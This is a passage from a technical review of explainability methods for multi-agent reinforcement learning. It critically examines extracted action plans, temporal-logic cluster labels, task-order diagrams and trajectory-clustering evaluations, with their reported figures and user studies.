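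*Towards Explaining Sequences of Actions in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (Wai, Geng and colleagues, 2023), which presents an earlier version of the method, shows a StarCraft episode with four tanks before and after abstraction. The plan covers 37 of the 40 dominant actions (four tanks in ten intervals). It omits two shots at a different enemy and one tank's move east while the others fire. This loss is small, but averaging over time and over episodes has already removed other details.

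The plan also omits which agent does what. In the second interval, the first and fourth tanks go south and the other two go north, but the plan lists only "south, north".

### What MEASE extracted

The researchers applied MEASE to four scenarios. Two come from *VMAS* (2022), a two-dimensional simulator of robot teams. The other two come from *MOSMAC* (Geng, Pateria and colleagues, 2025), a set of StarCraft II tasks that combine combat, safety and navigation. The researchers trained each team with QMIX, froze the policies, and recorded 1,000 episodes per scenario.

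| Scenario | Agents | Recorded events | Event categories | Episode categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Passage (VMAS) | 2 | 100,000 | 3,405 | 149 |
| Balance (VMAS) | 3 | 99,964 | 3,883 | 59 |
| 4t1sp (MOSMAC) | 4 | 37,647 | 8,012 | 48 |
| 4t8sp (MOSMAC) | 4 | 44,500 | 17,608 | 58 |

In 4t1sp, four tanks fight four enemies on the way to one strategic point, and in 4t8sp they pass through eight. The number of events for 4t8sp looks too low. It works out to an average of 44.5 steps per episode, but the published plan covers 254 steps. Most episodes may have ended early, or the researchers may have recorded fewer than 1,000 episodes.

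The 4t1sp plan has eight entries for 30 steps. The tanks move west, split up to the south and north, move west again, and advance east. They then fire together on enemies 1, 4, 2 and 3 in turn. The researchers add interpretations such as "Spread out" and "Focus fire", which are reasonable but don't come from the recordings. The 4t8sp plan is harder to follow, with 26 entries, many of which combine a move with "no-op", where an agent does nothing.

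Wai and colleagues used M = 2, but their plan for Balance lists two or three different actions in nine of its ten intervals. With three agents taking one action each, at most one action could be taken by two agents. Two consecutive entries are also identical and should have been merged. The researchers probably printed the plan from before the abstraction step.

Both StarCraft plans had appeared in earlier papers with the enemies numbered differently. The 4t1sp plan matches the 2023 plan for the 4t scenario, a battle with no strategic point to reach. The longer plan matches one that Wai, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Sequences of Actions in Multi-agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Models*, extracted from QMIX agents directed by a second network.

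### Running the plan

The researchers tested the plan by having agents carry it out in ten runs of 1,000 episodes each. They also tested three altered versions. They do not name the scenario, but the alterations fit only the 4t1sp plan.

| What controlled the tanks | Win rate | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Trained policy | 93.7% ± 3.4 | 19.53 |
| Extracted plan | 93.2% ± 1.1 | 19.59 |
| Plan with "south, north" changed to "west, north" at step 4 | 88.1% ± 1.2 | 19.26 |
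| Plan with "west" changed to "north, west" at step 8 | 69.9% ± 2.0 | 18.03 |
| Plan without the spreading moves | 19.8% ± 3.9 | 14.30 |

The plan's win rate is half a point below the policy's, a difference well within the spread of the results. The abstract describes this as "93% of the original MARL policy performance", which understates the result. The plan's own win rate is 93.2%, which is 99.5% of the policy's.

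This is a stronger test than any in the studies of TEMM, KARMA or MOHBA, because a bad summary could have failed it. The altered plans show that the details matter, since leaving out the spreading moves caused a drop of more than 70 points. Such results help an analyst identify which part of the team's behaviour wins the battle.

But the printed plan is not enough to run the test. The paper does not explain how the tanks were divided between south and north, and these are the moves that matter most.

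The paper also doesn't report how the researchers chose the plan from the 48 episode categories, or how many of the 1,000 episodes belonged to its category. If they picked a particularly successful plan, its win rate would be weak evidence of how the team usually plays. A simple control would be to replay a few winning recordings exactly. If these also won about 93% of the time, the plan's score would mostly show that the battle is repeatable, and MEASE's contribution would be to shorten the recording.

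### What a fixed plan leaves out

The plan depends only on time. It has no entry such as "if a tank is lost, retreat", so agents that follow it do the same thing whatever happens around them. They can match the policy's average result in a game that unfolds in much the same way every time.

In StarCraft battles, a fixed sequence of actions can often replace the policy. In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) trained policies that saw only the time step and the agent's identity, and tested them on the older StarCraft benchmark SMAC. On several maps, these policies did as well as ones that could see the battle. Training failed to produce a good policy on only four maps. Ellis and colleagues explain that if the starting state and the rules involve no chance, some fixed sequence of actions is as good as any policy.

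Wai and colleagues rate randomness as low in both of their StarCraft scenarios and high in both VMAS scenarios, where object positions change every time. They report running a plan only in StarCraft, where a fixed plan is most likely to work. In Balance, a plan to push up-left could easily fail when the target is on the right.

Even the StarCraft test may have been easier than the benchmark scenario. Geng, Pateria and colleagues (2024) describe a short four-tank scenario in a poster on MOSMAC, in which the tanks win by reaching a target whose position changes between episodes. The extracted plan does not include travelling to a changing target, so the test probably used a fixed target or scored only the battle.

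The trained tanks varied their actions between episodes. Each event category contains only identical events, so the 8,012 categories in 4t1sp are distinct combinations of joint action and time step. With episodes of at most 50 steps, that is an average of at least 160 different joint actions per step. If the frozen policies always took their highest-rated action, as QMIX normally does after training, this variation must come from differences in what the tanks observed. Much of it may be trivial, such as a tank firing one step later, but the plan replaces all of it with one action or pair of actions per interval.

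Equal win rates can't show whether the missing reactions matter. To find out, the researchers could move the tanks' starting positions or remove one tank halfway through, then run both the policy and the plan. If the policy still won and the plan lost, that would mean the plan leaves out an important part of the policy. If both lost, the policy itself might be little more than a fixed routine, and the plan would be a fair summary of it.

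Some trained teams follow fixed routines. *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues, 2025) describes four agents trained to predict one another's actions. Agents with memory that could observe their neighbours scored 9.97, while agents with no observations still scored 8.94. When two of the four were replaced with unfamiliar partners, the scores fell to 4.80 and 4.57 respectively. A fixed plan would have described the agents without observations accurately and, judging by the scores, the others fairly well.

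In *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, the same group (Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues, 2026) later examined 37 common multi-agent scenarios and found that policies without memory matched those with memory in over half of them. One of their measures is the share of the uncertainty about an agent's action that its current observation removes. Calculating this share separately for each time step would estimate how much behaviour no time-based plan could capture.

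Research on single agents often checks agreement action by action. *ReShap* (2026) defines the fidelity of a simplified policy as the share of states in which it chooses the same action as the original, and *ORCAID* (2026) reports reward and closeness of actions separately. A simplified policy can earn a high reward without always choosing the original's actions. In Ms. Pac-Man, a decision tree described in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) outperformed the policy it was meant to explain, so it must have acted differently in some states.

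Wai and colleagues could calculate a similar figure from their recordings by comparing the plan with each tank's action at every step. In the six steps from Balance, the M = 2 plan would match 13 of the 18 actions, or 72%, if all three agents followed it.

Decision trees can also replace a policy, and they react to observations. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) fits one tree per agent to 100,000 recorded decisions and checks agreement on 20,000 others. At a depth of 15, each tree has about 1,800 branching points, too many for a person to read. According to *Making Teams and Influencing Agents* (2025), an existing method that trains each agent's tree independently loses performance because the trees do not coordinate. MEASE avoids both the size and the coordination problems by using a single eight-entry plan for the whole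 team, but that plan does not react to observations.

### What 31 people thought of the plans

Wai and colleagues also ran an online study with 31 participants with varying experience of strategy games. Each person watched ten StarCraft episodes, five from each scenario, first without an explanation and then with one. They rated six statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The scores below are medians.

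| Aspect | Statements about the explanation | 4t1sp | 4t8sp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | It helps people understand the team's actions; it is clear and easy to follow | 3.9 | 4.0 |
| Usefulness | It contains accurate information; it contains useful information | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| Satisfaction | They can trust and rely on it; they are satisfied with its quality | 3.8 | 3.8 |

Participants clearly liked the explanations, but the study has no usable comparison. The researchers call the first viewing a baseline but report no separate scores for it. Such scores would be hard to interpret, because all six statements are about an explanation that participants had not seen at that point. Participants always saw the explained version second, when they already knew the episode, and never compared the plan with another kind of explanation.

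The ratings measure participants' opinions of the plan rather than their understanding of it. The researchers could have asked participants to predict what the tanks would do next, or what they would do if an enemy appeared somewhere else. The second question would have been especially revealing because the plan doesn't help answer it. Someone who rates the plan trustworthy after watching typical episodes could easily rely on it in an unusual one. In a 2024 study with a similar design, the group reported overall agreement of 86.67% for 4t and 83.33% for 4t8sp.

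### Identical agents with a fixed menu of actions

MEASE assumes that all agents are the same type and choose from the same list of discrete actions. The M threshold relies on this because it counts how many agents took the same action. In a team of cooks and servers, "move left" might mean fetching an onion for one agent and delivering a dish for another, so counting them together would be misleading.

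Continuous actions are a problem too. The agents that control HalfCheetah's limbs set motor torques, and two torques are almost never exactly equal, so at a vigilance of 1 nearly every event would get its own category. An analyst could round the torques into a few levels, but the choice of levels would affect which actions count as the same.

The researchers suggest adding state information to future explanations. This would address the most serious gap in the current plans, since an entry could then show under what conditions the team acts as well as when.

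## Adding labels, task orders and rewards to the groups

The entries in a MEASE plan list actions and times but not circumstances. A cluster provides even less information, because it groups similar trajectories without showing what they have in common. Other systems add some of the missing information using logical formulas, the order in which agents complete tasks, or the rewards they earn.

### Formulas for StarCraft strategies

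In *A Framework for Understanding and Visualizing Strategies of RL Agents*, Sequeira, Elenius and colleagues (2022) cluster recordings of StarCraft II battles and then search for formulas that describe each cluster. A single policy controls all the units in their experiments, so the training is not multi-agent. However, the method needs only recordings, so it could also describe a team with several policies.

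The policy's force starts at the bottom of a map and has to destroy a command centre at the top. Terrain may block any of the three lanes between them. Two secondary buildings with enemy guards stand halfway up, and most of these buildings supply reinforcements once the guards are dead. The most valuable is the Starport, which supplies aircraft that no enemy unit can shoot down.

The researchers recorded 1,000 episodes with each of three controllers. An expert program followed six hand-written rules and destroyed the command centre in 52% of episodes. A trained agent destroyed it in 13%, and an agent that acted at random did so in 4%.

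Software describes each step with 51 features, such as whether aircraft are present or whether ground units are targeting the command centre. It then turns each episode into an embedding with two parts:

- For conditions, it adds up how often each one holds, giving early steps more weight. A condition that holds at the first step adds 1, and one that holds 100 steps later adds 0.37.
- For actions, it measures how closely one follows another. A gap of one step counts 0.37 and a gap of five steps only 0.007, so this part mostly reflects what happens within a few steps.

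Hierarchical clustering with complete linkage then groups 900 of the expert's episodes and, separately, 900 of the trained agent's. The number of clusters is chosen using a score that compares the spread between clusters with the spread inside them, whereas Soulé and colleagues set it by hand. This gave four clusters each for the expert and the trained agent.

To describe a cluster, the software fills in templates written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time. One template links a condition C to an action A:

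F( C and X( G[0, d; r] A ) )

F means "at some point in the episode", X means "from the next step", and G[0, d; r] means "for the next d steps, at least a share r of the time". The formula includes r because a trained agent that attacks on 95% of steps would fail a strict "always" test. For one of the expert's clusters, the software found a formula with "aircraft are present" as C, "aircraft target the command centre" as A, d = 60 and r = 1. This means that at some point the force has aircraft, and from the next step they target the command centre for 60 steps without a break. Every episode in the cluster satisfies this formula, and none of the random agent's episodes do.

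The second template describes an action that continues until a goal is reached, such as "ground units target the command centre until it is destroyed".

### How well the formulas fit

The table gives one action formula for each cluster, with the share of episodes that satisfy it.

| Controller | Episodes in cluster | Formula in plain words | Share of cluster | Share of random agent's episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
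| Expert | 245 | Ground units target the command centre until it is destroyed | 39% | 1% |
| Expert | 224 | With no defended Starport on the map, ground units do nothing for 200 steps | 45% | under 1% |
| Expert | 224 | Ground units target the command centre until it is destroyed | 71% | 1% |
| Expert | 207 | Aircraft target the command centre until it is destroyed | 100% | 0% |
| Trained agent | 535 | With no enemy Marauders left, ground units target the command centre at the next step | 70% | 24% |
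| Trained agent | 158 | Aircraft attack until the command centre is destroyed | 54% | under 1% |
| Trained agent | 205 | See below | | |
| Trained agent | 2 | Too few episodes to describe | | |

The expert's rules are known, so its clusters can be used to check the method, and the formulas match the rules well. For example, one rule sends only the aircraft to attack the command centre, and another has the force do nothing if no other rule applies. The check is easier to pass than it looks, though, because Sequeira and colleagues chose the features partly by looking at the expert's rules. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (2026), which derives logical rules from recorded states and actions, also needs someone to supply the vocabulary first.

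The formulas are less useful for telling clusters apart. Two of the expert's clusters get the same formula, and in two clusters the formula is false for more than half of the episodes. This is partly because the software scores each formula against the random agent rather than the other clusters. *Learning Probabilistic Temporal Logic Specifications for Stochastic Systems* (2025) describes a method for learning formulas that distinguish desirable strategies from undesirable ones. Learning formulas that distinguish each cluster from the rest in a similar way would work better here.

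The score itself can mislead too. If a share p of the cluster and a share q of the random episodes satisfy a formula, its score is

p × ln(p / q) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p) / (1 − q))

provided that p is at least as large as q. This grows without limit as q approaches 0, so the researchers keep both shares very slightly away from 0 and 1. The aircraft formula scores 23.03, which is simply the maximum that this adjustment allows. If just one random episode in 1,000 had satisfied it, the score would have been 6.9. In the expert's cautious cluster, one formula that fits 34% of episodes scores 7.27, while another that fits 45% scores only 1.78, because a few random episodes happened to satisfy it.

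The formulas are much less informative for the trained agent. The researchers interpret the formula for its largest cluster as attacking the command centre once certain enemies are gone. But d is 0 in this formula, so a single step of targeting satisfies it, and the random agent satisfied it in 24% of its episodes. Based on the replays, the researchers describe the agent in this same cluster as trying to capture a secondary building and then wandering around the middle of the map.

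The published table almost certainly swaps the formulas for the two remaining clusters. A share of two episodes can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, but the table lists 96%, 99% and 85% for the cluster of two. For the cluster of 205, it lists only 50% and 100%. According to the table, both secondary buildings were also gone at some point in all 205 episodes, but the agent destroyed both in only about 50 of its 1,000 episodes.

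Sequeira and colleagues sensibly decline to interpret the formulas for the cluster of two episodes. They interpret the other set and find that it matches what they saw in the replays of the 205 episodes. If the two sets are swapped, the formulas they interpreted came from only two episodes. The set they ignored fits the replays better, since it shows the force losing all its units. Evidently a formula can seem to confirm an analyst's impression even when it belongs to a different cluster.

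### Can people use the formulas?

The researchers call their descriptions "easily understood" but did not test them on anyone else. Such claims often go untested. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, reviewed 25 papers that claimed people could interpret temporal logic, and none had tested the claim on anyone but their authors.

They then ran their own test with 62 participants, who had to decide whether a formula guaranteed that a team would win a game of capture the flag. Average accuracy was 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Participants tended to accept formulas as valid, so they usually missed the ones that allowed the team to lose. Translating the symbols into English or drawing them as a tree made no significant difference. In a follow-up, Hurley and colleagues (2024) report an accuracy of 65%, which active learning exercises did not significantly improve.

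Working out everything a formula permits is harder than understanding a sentence about one cluster, so SRI's labels may be easier to use than these results suggest. But readers are likely to make the same mistake with the labels. Someone who sees "ground units target the command centre" could easily assume a sustained attack, when the formula requires only one step of targeting.

### Task orders from local recordings

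*Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2026) summarises the behaviour of teams in which each agent acts on its own local observations. Its method takes a single episode and shows which agents completed each task and what is known about the order of the tasks, without measuring distances or forming clusters.

The result is a Hasse diagram, a graph whose arrows run from earlier items to later ones and which leaves two items unconnected when their order is unknown. The algorithm has four steps:

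1. Use the rewards and changes of state in each agent's trajectory to list the tasks it completed, in order.
2. Go through the lists one agent at a time. If a task already has a node, add the agent's name to it. Otherwise, create a node.
3. Draw an arrow to each task from the one that the same agent completed just before it, or from a start node if it was the agent's first.
4. Delete every arrow that a longer path makes redundant.

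Suppose robot 1 checks the stairs, fights a fire and rescues a victim. Robot 2 helps with the stairs and the victim but not the fire, while robot 3 only removes an obstacle. The robots' task lists give arrows from stairs to fire, from fire to victim and from stairs to victim. The algorithm deletes the arrow from stairs to victim because the path through the fire already implies it. The obstacle connects only to the start because no robot's list shows whether it was removed before or after another task.

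The diagram preserves the division of labour, which a MEASE plan loses. The researchers prove that every path agrees with each agent's order of tasks, and that each agent's full task list appears along some path. However, the algorithm needs a separate name for each completion of a task, because a cook who chops, passes and chops again would otherwise create arrows in both directions between "chop" and "pass", which a Hasse diagram does not allow.

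An arrow from a single episode is also weak evidence for the paper's interpretation that one task "must" precede another, because it shows only that one did. Robot 1 might just as readily have fought the fire first.

The method answers questions by combining diagrams from many episodes. For "When do agents 2 and 4 do task C?", it compares the points where they complete C with the other points in the diagrams, and a standard algorithm finds the shortest logical condition that separates them. The answer uses "must" for known conditions and "may" for tasks whose order relative to C is uncertain. In the paper's example, task A must be complete and task B may need to be. The answer also lists "agent 2 must complete task C" as a condition for agent 2 to complete task C, which only repeats the question. For "Why not?" questions, the method finds the conditions missing from a given situation, and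 for "What?" questions, it lists the tasks that follow.

### How compact are the summaries?

The researchers tested the method in four grid worlds, where agents rescue victims, collect food, deliver warehouse goods or open doors for one another. Agents see one cell in each direction, or up to four in the door-opening world. The researchers trained teams with two algorithms, one that shares experience between agents during training and one that trains each agent independently. The independent algorithm had trouble converging in the larger settings, so they tested it on smaller versions of two worlds.

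The baseline adapts a single-agent method by drawing a separate graph for each agent, because no existing method summarised decentralised teams. The table shows the largest setting in each world for teams that shared experience. The last two columns count the conditions in answers to "When?" questions.

| World | Agents | Tasks | Nodes in one Hasse diagram | Nodes in baseline | "Must" and "may" conditions | Baseline conditions |
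|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search and rescue | 9 | 7 | 8 | 534 | 9 and 2 | 54 |
| Foraging | 9 | 9 | 10 | 723 | 13 and 11 | 104 |
| Warehouse | 4 | 19 | 20 | 1,274 | 0 and 153 | 267 |
| Door opening | 7 | 6 | 7 | 265 | 8 and 3 | 20 |

Both methods process 100 episodes in under a second. But the comparison of node counts is unfair, because a Hasse diagram covers one episode and the baseline covers 100. In search and rescue, all 100 episodes produced different diagrams. Showing them all would take 800 nodes, more than the baseline's 534.

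Boggess and colleagues suggest showing a representative diagram, such as the most frequent one, but here each of the 100 diagrams occurred only once. They point out that the diagrams had only six different numbers of arrows. Two diagrams can have equally many arrows and entirely different orders, so the six numbers don't necessarily correspond to six kinds of behaviour. Clustering the episodes would be useful here. An analyst could measure distance by the number of arrows that two diagrams do not share, and label each group with the arrows that all its members have.

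In the warehouse, agents hardly depend on one another. Its diagrams have 20 nodes and 19 arrows, so every task has exactly one predecessor and no task brings together agents arriving from different tasks. The method therefore finds no definite conditions and lists 153 possible ones. This result is accurate, but "these robots work independently" would be a far better explanation.

### Two studies that tested answers

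In the first of two user studies, 20 people answered questions such as whether one task must always come before another. They averaged 4.25 correct answers out of 6 with the new summaries and 3.1 with the baseline, a statistically significant difference. Participants knew their scores when they rated the summaries, but rated the new ones significantly higher on only one of seven qualities, completeness.

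The interface converted the Hasse diagrams into a table of agents and tasks with a list of ordering rules, so participants did not see the diagrams themselves. It showed the three most frequent plans. The study is therefore evidence that the information in the diagrams is useful, but it does not show that people can read them.

In the second study, 21 people answered questions using the "When?", "Why not?" and "What?" explanations. They did significantly better than with the baseline on all three types, by more than two standard deviations. They also rated the new explanations higher on all seven qualities.

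Some of this advantage came from the choice of questions. In one example, participants had to select every task that could happen after robot 2 checks the stairs, and the explanation lists exactly those tasks, including the uncertain ones. The baseline never lists uncertain tasks, so its users could not have found them all. Even so, counting correct answers is a better test than the agreement ratings that Wai and colleagues collected for MEASE. Asking participants what the team will do in an episode that neither explanation covers would be better still.

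### Rewards and replays in MIXTAPE

MIXTAPE is a software platform for training teams of agents and examining them afterwards. The only detailed account is *MIXTAPE* by Kitware, which developed the platform with Penn State University and invites potential users to get in touch. According to Penn State's *Middleware for Interactive XAI with Tree-based AI Performance Evaluation*, the US Army sponsored the project from February 2024 to February 2026.

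MIXTAPE's web page can show two episodes side by side. Next to the replays, a chart breaks down the reward by objective, and another view groups the agents. MIXTAPE can also represent a policy as a state machine, a diagram of situations and the transitions between them. Kitware has released the core components as open-source software.

The breakdown is useful because a single total hides trade-offs, as with the two very different situations that both scored 0.85 on KARMA's resilience reward. Unlike clustering, the chart needs no distance measure, but a designer must already have divided the reward into meaningful parts. The chart can't show a motive that none of those parts measures.

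Kitware describes the agent groups as based on activity inside the agents' networks, so they are not trajectory clusters, and an analyst needs access to the policies. The technique builds on research into human coordination. *Symbolic dynamics of joint brain states during dyadic coordination* (2024) assigns each person's brain activity to one of a set of states, then combines the states of two people into a joint symbol. Pairs showed mostly the same symbols under different conditions, and the main differences were in how they moved between symbols. If this also holds for trained agents, a plot of their groups could look the same whether they were coordinating well or badly, and the analyst would need to study the transitions between groups.

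Kitware has extended the approach from pairs to larger teams but does not explain how. The number of possible combinations is an obvious difficulty. With five states per agent, two agents have 25 joint symbols and ten agents have almost ten million.

Kitware's account describes what MIXTAPE contains but gives no evidence that it helps people understand a team. Kitware reports testing that the software runs on high-performance computers and can generate realistic maps. It says the state machines "proved particularly valuable for understanding failure modes", but gives no example or figures. Its stated approach includes user studies, but it reports no results from them.

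Earlier research suggests that a reward chart alone may not be enough to help people understand an agent. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) tested a related display on 124 people, with bars showing how much reward of each type an agent expected. Participants understood the agent significantly better than a control group did only when they saw these bars together with maps of what the agent was focusing on. MIXTAPE combines several displays, so it may do better than a reward chart alone, but this needs testing.

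Kitware is also experimenting with a language model that describes recorded games in words. Other researchers already use language models to label clusters.

### What new episodes can check

A temporal-logic formula is the easiest of these labels to check, because software can test whether it is true of any new recording. Sequeira and colleagues set aside a tenth of their episodes for evaluation but do not report separate results for them. Such a check would show whether the pattern recurs, but a recurring formula can still describe the scenario more than the strategy. For example, the command centre has no defenders at some point in every episode of the expert's direct-attack cluster, but this is also true of about half of the random agent's episodes, since the game often starts that way.

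One new episode can disprove a claim that one task must come before another. If the robots always checked the stairs before fighting the fire, an analyst could start an episode with the stairs already checked, or place the fire closer to the robots. If the team then went straight to the fire, the analyst would know that the order had depended on the layout. The analyst can't learn this from the diagrams, which record only the order in which tasks were completed.

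An accurate breakdown of a team's rewards can still mislead readers about what the team was trying to do. For example, agents that earn points for reaching a target may have been chasing enemies who happened to be standing there. Replaying the episode with the enemies elsewhere would help to show whether the agents were pursuing the target or the enemies.

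## Checking whether the clusters are real and readable

Clustering algorithms return groups whether or not the data contain any, so a group of recordings described by a formula or a task order may be an accident. Wu, Bien and Panigrahi (2025), in *Hierarchical Clustering With Confidence*, generated 2,000 data sets of 30 points, each from a single bell-shaped cloud. They built a cluster tree for each data set and tested all but the smallest merges, stopping when the two groups in a merge differed significantly. This procedure found more than one cluster in 60.8% of the data sets with an ordinary statistical test, and in under 1% with a test that accounts for the clustering.

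An ordinary test for a difference between clusters fails because the algorithm has already grouped similar points, so the groups are bound to differ. *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering* (Gao, Bien and Witten, 2020) points out that fresh data does not solve the problem. Suppose k-means splits numbers spread evenly from 0 to 1 into two groups, with averages near 0.25 and 0.75. If an analyst then assigns each number in a new sample to the nearer average, the new groups will also have averages near 0.25 and 0.75. The difference between the groups is large and repeatable, even though the data has no clusters. Held-out episodes can therefore show that a pattern recurs without showing that a team has two separate kinds of behaviour.

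Researchers have also checked whether clustering can recover known policies, help repair a policy, and produce results that people can read. The main studies all concern single agents, so these checks need some changes before they apply to teams.

### Recovering known policies

Hu, Wang and Du (2025), in *Policy-Based Trajectory Clustering in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, mixed recordings from known policies, hid the labels, and tested whether clustering could separate the policies again. Their method gives each cluster its own policy and looks for the clusters and policies that make the recorded actions most probable:

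J = Σ over trajectories Σ over steps log P(action | state, policy of the trajectory's cluster)

Suppose one policy gives a probability of 0.9 to each of ten actions in a trajectory, and another gives 0.6. The log-probabilities sum to about −1.05 and −5.11, so the trajectory belongs with the first policy. This comparison doesn't require measuring the distance between trajectories, so two trajectories can share a cluster even if they visit entirely different states, as long as the same policy gives the highest probability to the actions in both.

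The first of the group's two algorithms, Policy-Guided K-means (PG-Kmeans), works much like ordinary k-means, with policies in place of centres:

1. Assign the trajectories to clusters at random.
2. For each cluster, train a network to imitate the actions in its trajectories.
3. Move each trajectory to the cluster whose network gives its actions the highest probability.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no trajectory moves.

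If training finds the best policy for each cluster, every round that moves a trajectory raises J. The number of possible assignments is finite, so the algorithm must eventually stop. In the experiments, it always stopped within 20 rounds.

The second algorithm, the Centroid-Attracted Autoencoder (CAAE), uses one pair of networks for all the clusters. An encoder turns a whole trajectory into a vector, and a decoder predicts each action from that vector and the current observation. Training penalises wrong predictions and the squared distance from each vector to the nearest of k movable centres. Another term in the loss keeps the centres apart so they don't collapse into a single point.

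Hu and colleagues score the results with normalised mutual information:

NMI = 2 × I(C, L) / (H(C) + H(L))

H(L) is the uncertainty about a random trajectory's true label, and H(C) is the uncertainty about its cluster. I(C, L) is how much knowing the cluster reduces uncertainty about the label. The score is 1 when clusters and labels match perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated.

The tests used four simulated bodies, each with recordings from a mediocre and an expert policy, and four navigation tasks the researchers built themselves. The last two columns show ordinary k-means applied to each episode's return and to embeddings from a variational autoencoder (VAE).

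| Task | Policies | PG-Kmeans | CAAE | k-means on return | k-means on VAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.00 |
| Ant | 2 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Walker2d | 2 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.23 | 0.00 |
| Hopper | 2 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.00 |
| Diagonal | 5 | 0.92 | 0.87 | no reward | 0.10 |
| Takeball | 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | no reward | 0.00 |
| Pathfollowing | 3 | 0.12 | 0.15 | no reward | 0.03 |
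| Extra | 3 | 0.02 | 0.43 | no reward | 0.04 |

These are good results for six of the eight tasks. HalfCheetah is an easy test because the return alone nearly separates the two policies. Ant is much more convincing because the return there barely helps to tell them apart. The VAE had the same encoder and decoder structure as CAAE, yet its clusters contained almost no information about which policy produced a recording. MOHBA trains its embeddings differently, so its maps may well do better, but the VAE result shows that a trained embedding doesn't necessarily separate policies.

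Both algorithms failed on Pathfollowing, where the three policies disagree only near the start. Suppose two policies differ at two steps out of 40. A single network that gives each option a probability of 0.5 at those steps lowers J by only about 1.4 per trajectory, so separating the policies would improve J very little. If they differed at 20 steps, J would fall by about 13.9. An operator might care a great deal about a rare difference, such as what an agent does in the first seconds of a surge, and clustering with this objective could easily miss it.

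On Pathfollowing and Extra, CAAE runs with lower training loss did not score noticeably better. Without the true labels, an analyst could not have told from the loss which runs had failed.

For PG-Kmeans, J was more useful. The scores in the table come from repeating the algorithm and keeping the run with the highest J. A single run averaged only 0.50 on HalfCheetah and 0.26 on Hopper, where a quarter of the runs scored 0.99 or more. If the researchers kept the best of five, as their comparison with another method suggests, the chance of at least one good Hopper run was 1 − 0.75^5, or 76%. They report success in 80% of cases, so J seems to identify a good run when there is one. (The average of 0.99 for Hopper appears to leave out the other 20%.)

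NMI also needs care, because it can fall even when no cluster mixes policies. If two equally common policies each split into two equal clusters, the score would be 2 × 1 / (2 + 1) = 0.67. CAAE's score on Hopper falls to 0.66 with four centres instead of two (presumably the number used for the table), so the drop may reflect this kind of splitting rather than a serious failure. NMI can also favour too many groups, as it did with the ten trajectories in the purity example. *Resampled Mutual Information for Clustering and Community Detection* (2024) describes *adjusted* mutual information, which subtracts the score expected by chance. *Normalized mutual information is a biased measure for classification and community detection* (Jerdee, Kirkley and Newman, 2023) found that NMI's bias significantly changed which algorithms looked best on network data.

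### Two correct answers

Sometimes the recordings fit two different sets of policies equally well. Hu and colleagues give an example with two states and two actions, which can be adapted to autoscaling. Suppose each recording holds a single step, in which demand is high or low and an agent adds or removes a replica. The two policies could be "always add" and "always remove", or they could be "follow demand" and "do the opposite". Both pairs produce the same four recordings, and if high and low demand are equally common, knowing a recording's cluster under one pair doesn't help predict its cluster under the other.

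The same problem occurred in an experiment that the researchers later dropped. Four numbered balls lay in four fixed positions, in a new order each time, and each expert always fetched the ball with its own number. The algorithm almost always grouped the recordings by the position of the fetched ball rather than its number. This grouping was valid, since four agents that each went to a fixed position would have produced the same mix of recordings. The algorithm grouped them by number only when its starting clusters already had an NMI above 0.6 with the intended ones.

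Knowing that several recordings came from the same agent would have helped, because an agent that fetched ball 2 from three different positions could not be following a position rule. More recordings without this information would not have helped. Team logs usually include it, but an analyst who pools all the agents' trajectories loses it.

Abdel Sadek, Nulli and colleagues (2024), in *'Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories'*, tried to reproduce an earlier study that explains an agent's decisions by pointing to clusters of its training trajectories. In a simple grid world, they found all three behaviours reported in the original study, such as falling into lava. They found one of three in the submarine game Seaquest and none in HalfCheetah. They had to write the code for Seaquest and HalfCheetah from scratch, so the failures may partly reflect differences in the set-up. In the grid world,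 all the trajectories in a cluster had the same length when they clustered 60 trajectories, but not when they clustered 250, so length may have shaped the clusters from the smaller set as much as behaviour did.

In a team, researchers can check clusters against both the known policy of each agent and the known combination of policies. They could train several teams, swap some of their members, and test whether clustering recognises an agent's policy regardless of its partners. Four agents with three possible policies each already give 81 combinations to record. The imitation networks would also need each agent's history, because without it one policy that responds differently to the same observation depending on what the agent saw earlier would look like two. The hide-and-seek comparison came close to such a test but had no score, and KARMA's purity scores came from agents whose roles forced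 them to differ.

### From a cluster to a repair

Clusters can also be useful by helping someone find a fault. *Discovering Behavioral Modes in Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Using Trajectory Clustering* applies this test to Mountain Car, where a car in a valley has to reach the top of the right-hand hill. The car often needs to reverse up the left-hand hill first to gain energy. It loses one point per step and earns 100 at the goal, so a higher reward means a faster trip.

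The researchers ran a trained policy from 100 starting states and recorded the activity of the 64 units in its second-to-last layer at every step. They reduced these 64 numbers to 13 with PaCMAP, a projection method similar in purpose to t-SNE and UMAP. The TRACLUS algorithm then cut each trajectory where it changed sharply and grouped nearby segments. It classed many segments as noise, which the researchers then assigned to the nearest clusters.

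Without PaCMAP, TRACLUS found 17 clusters, and at least one mixed three behaviours: accelerating right while moving right, accelerating left while moving right, and accelerating left while moving left. With PaCMAP it found 42 clusters, which the researchers consider more meaningful. But smaller clusters usually mix fewer behaviours, so a fair comparison would have used the same number of clusters for both. The researchers also chose PaCMAP's most important setting by looking for maps that separated the data clearly, which favours settings that make clusters appear.

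They then examined the states where the car has barely enough energy to reach the goal directly. In one cluster, the car accelerated right, as if to climb straight to the goal. One episode in this cluster then turned back. In another cluster, the car switched direction at the start for no apparent benefit. The researchers replaced the first few actions by hand:

| Starting state | Change | Reward before | Reward after |
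|---|---|---|---|
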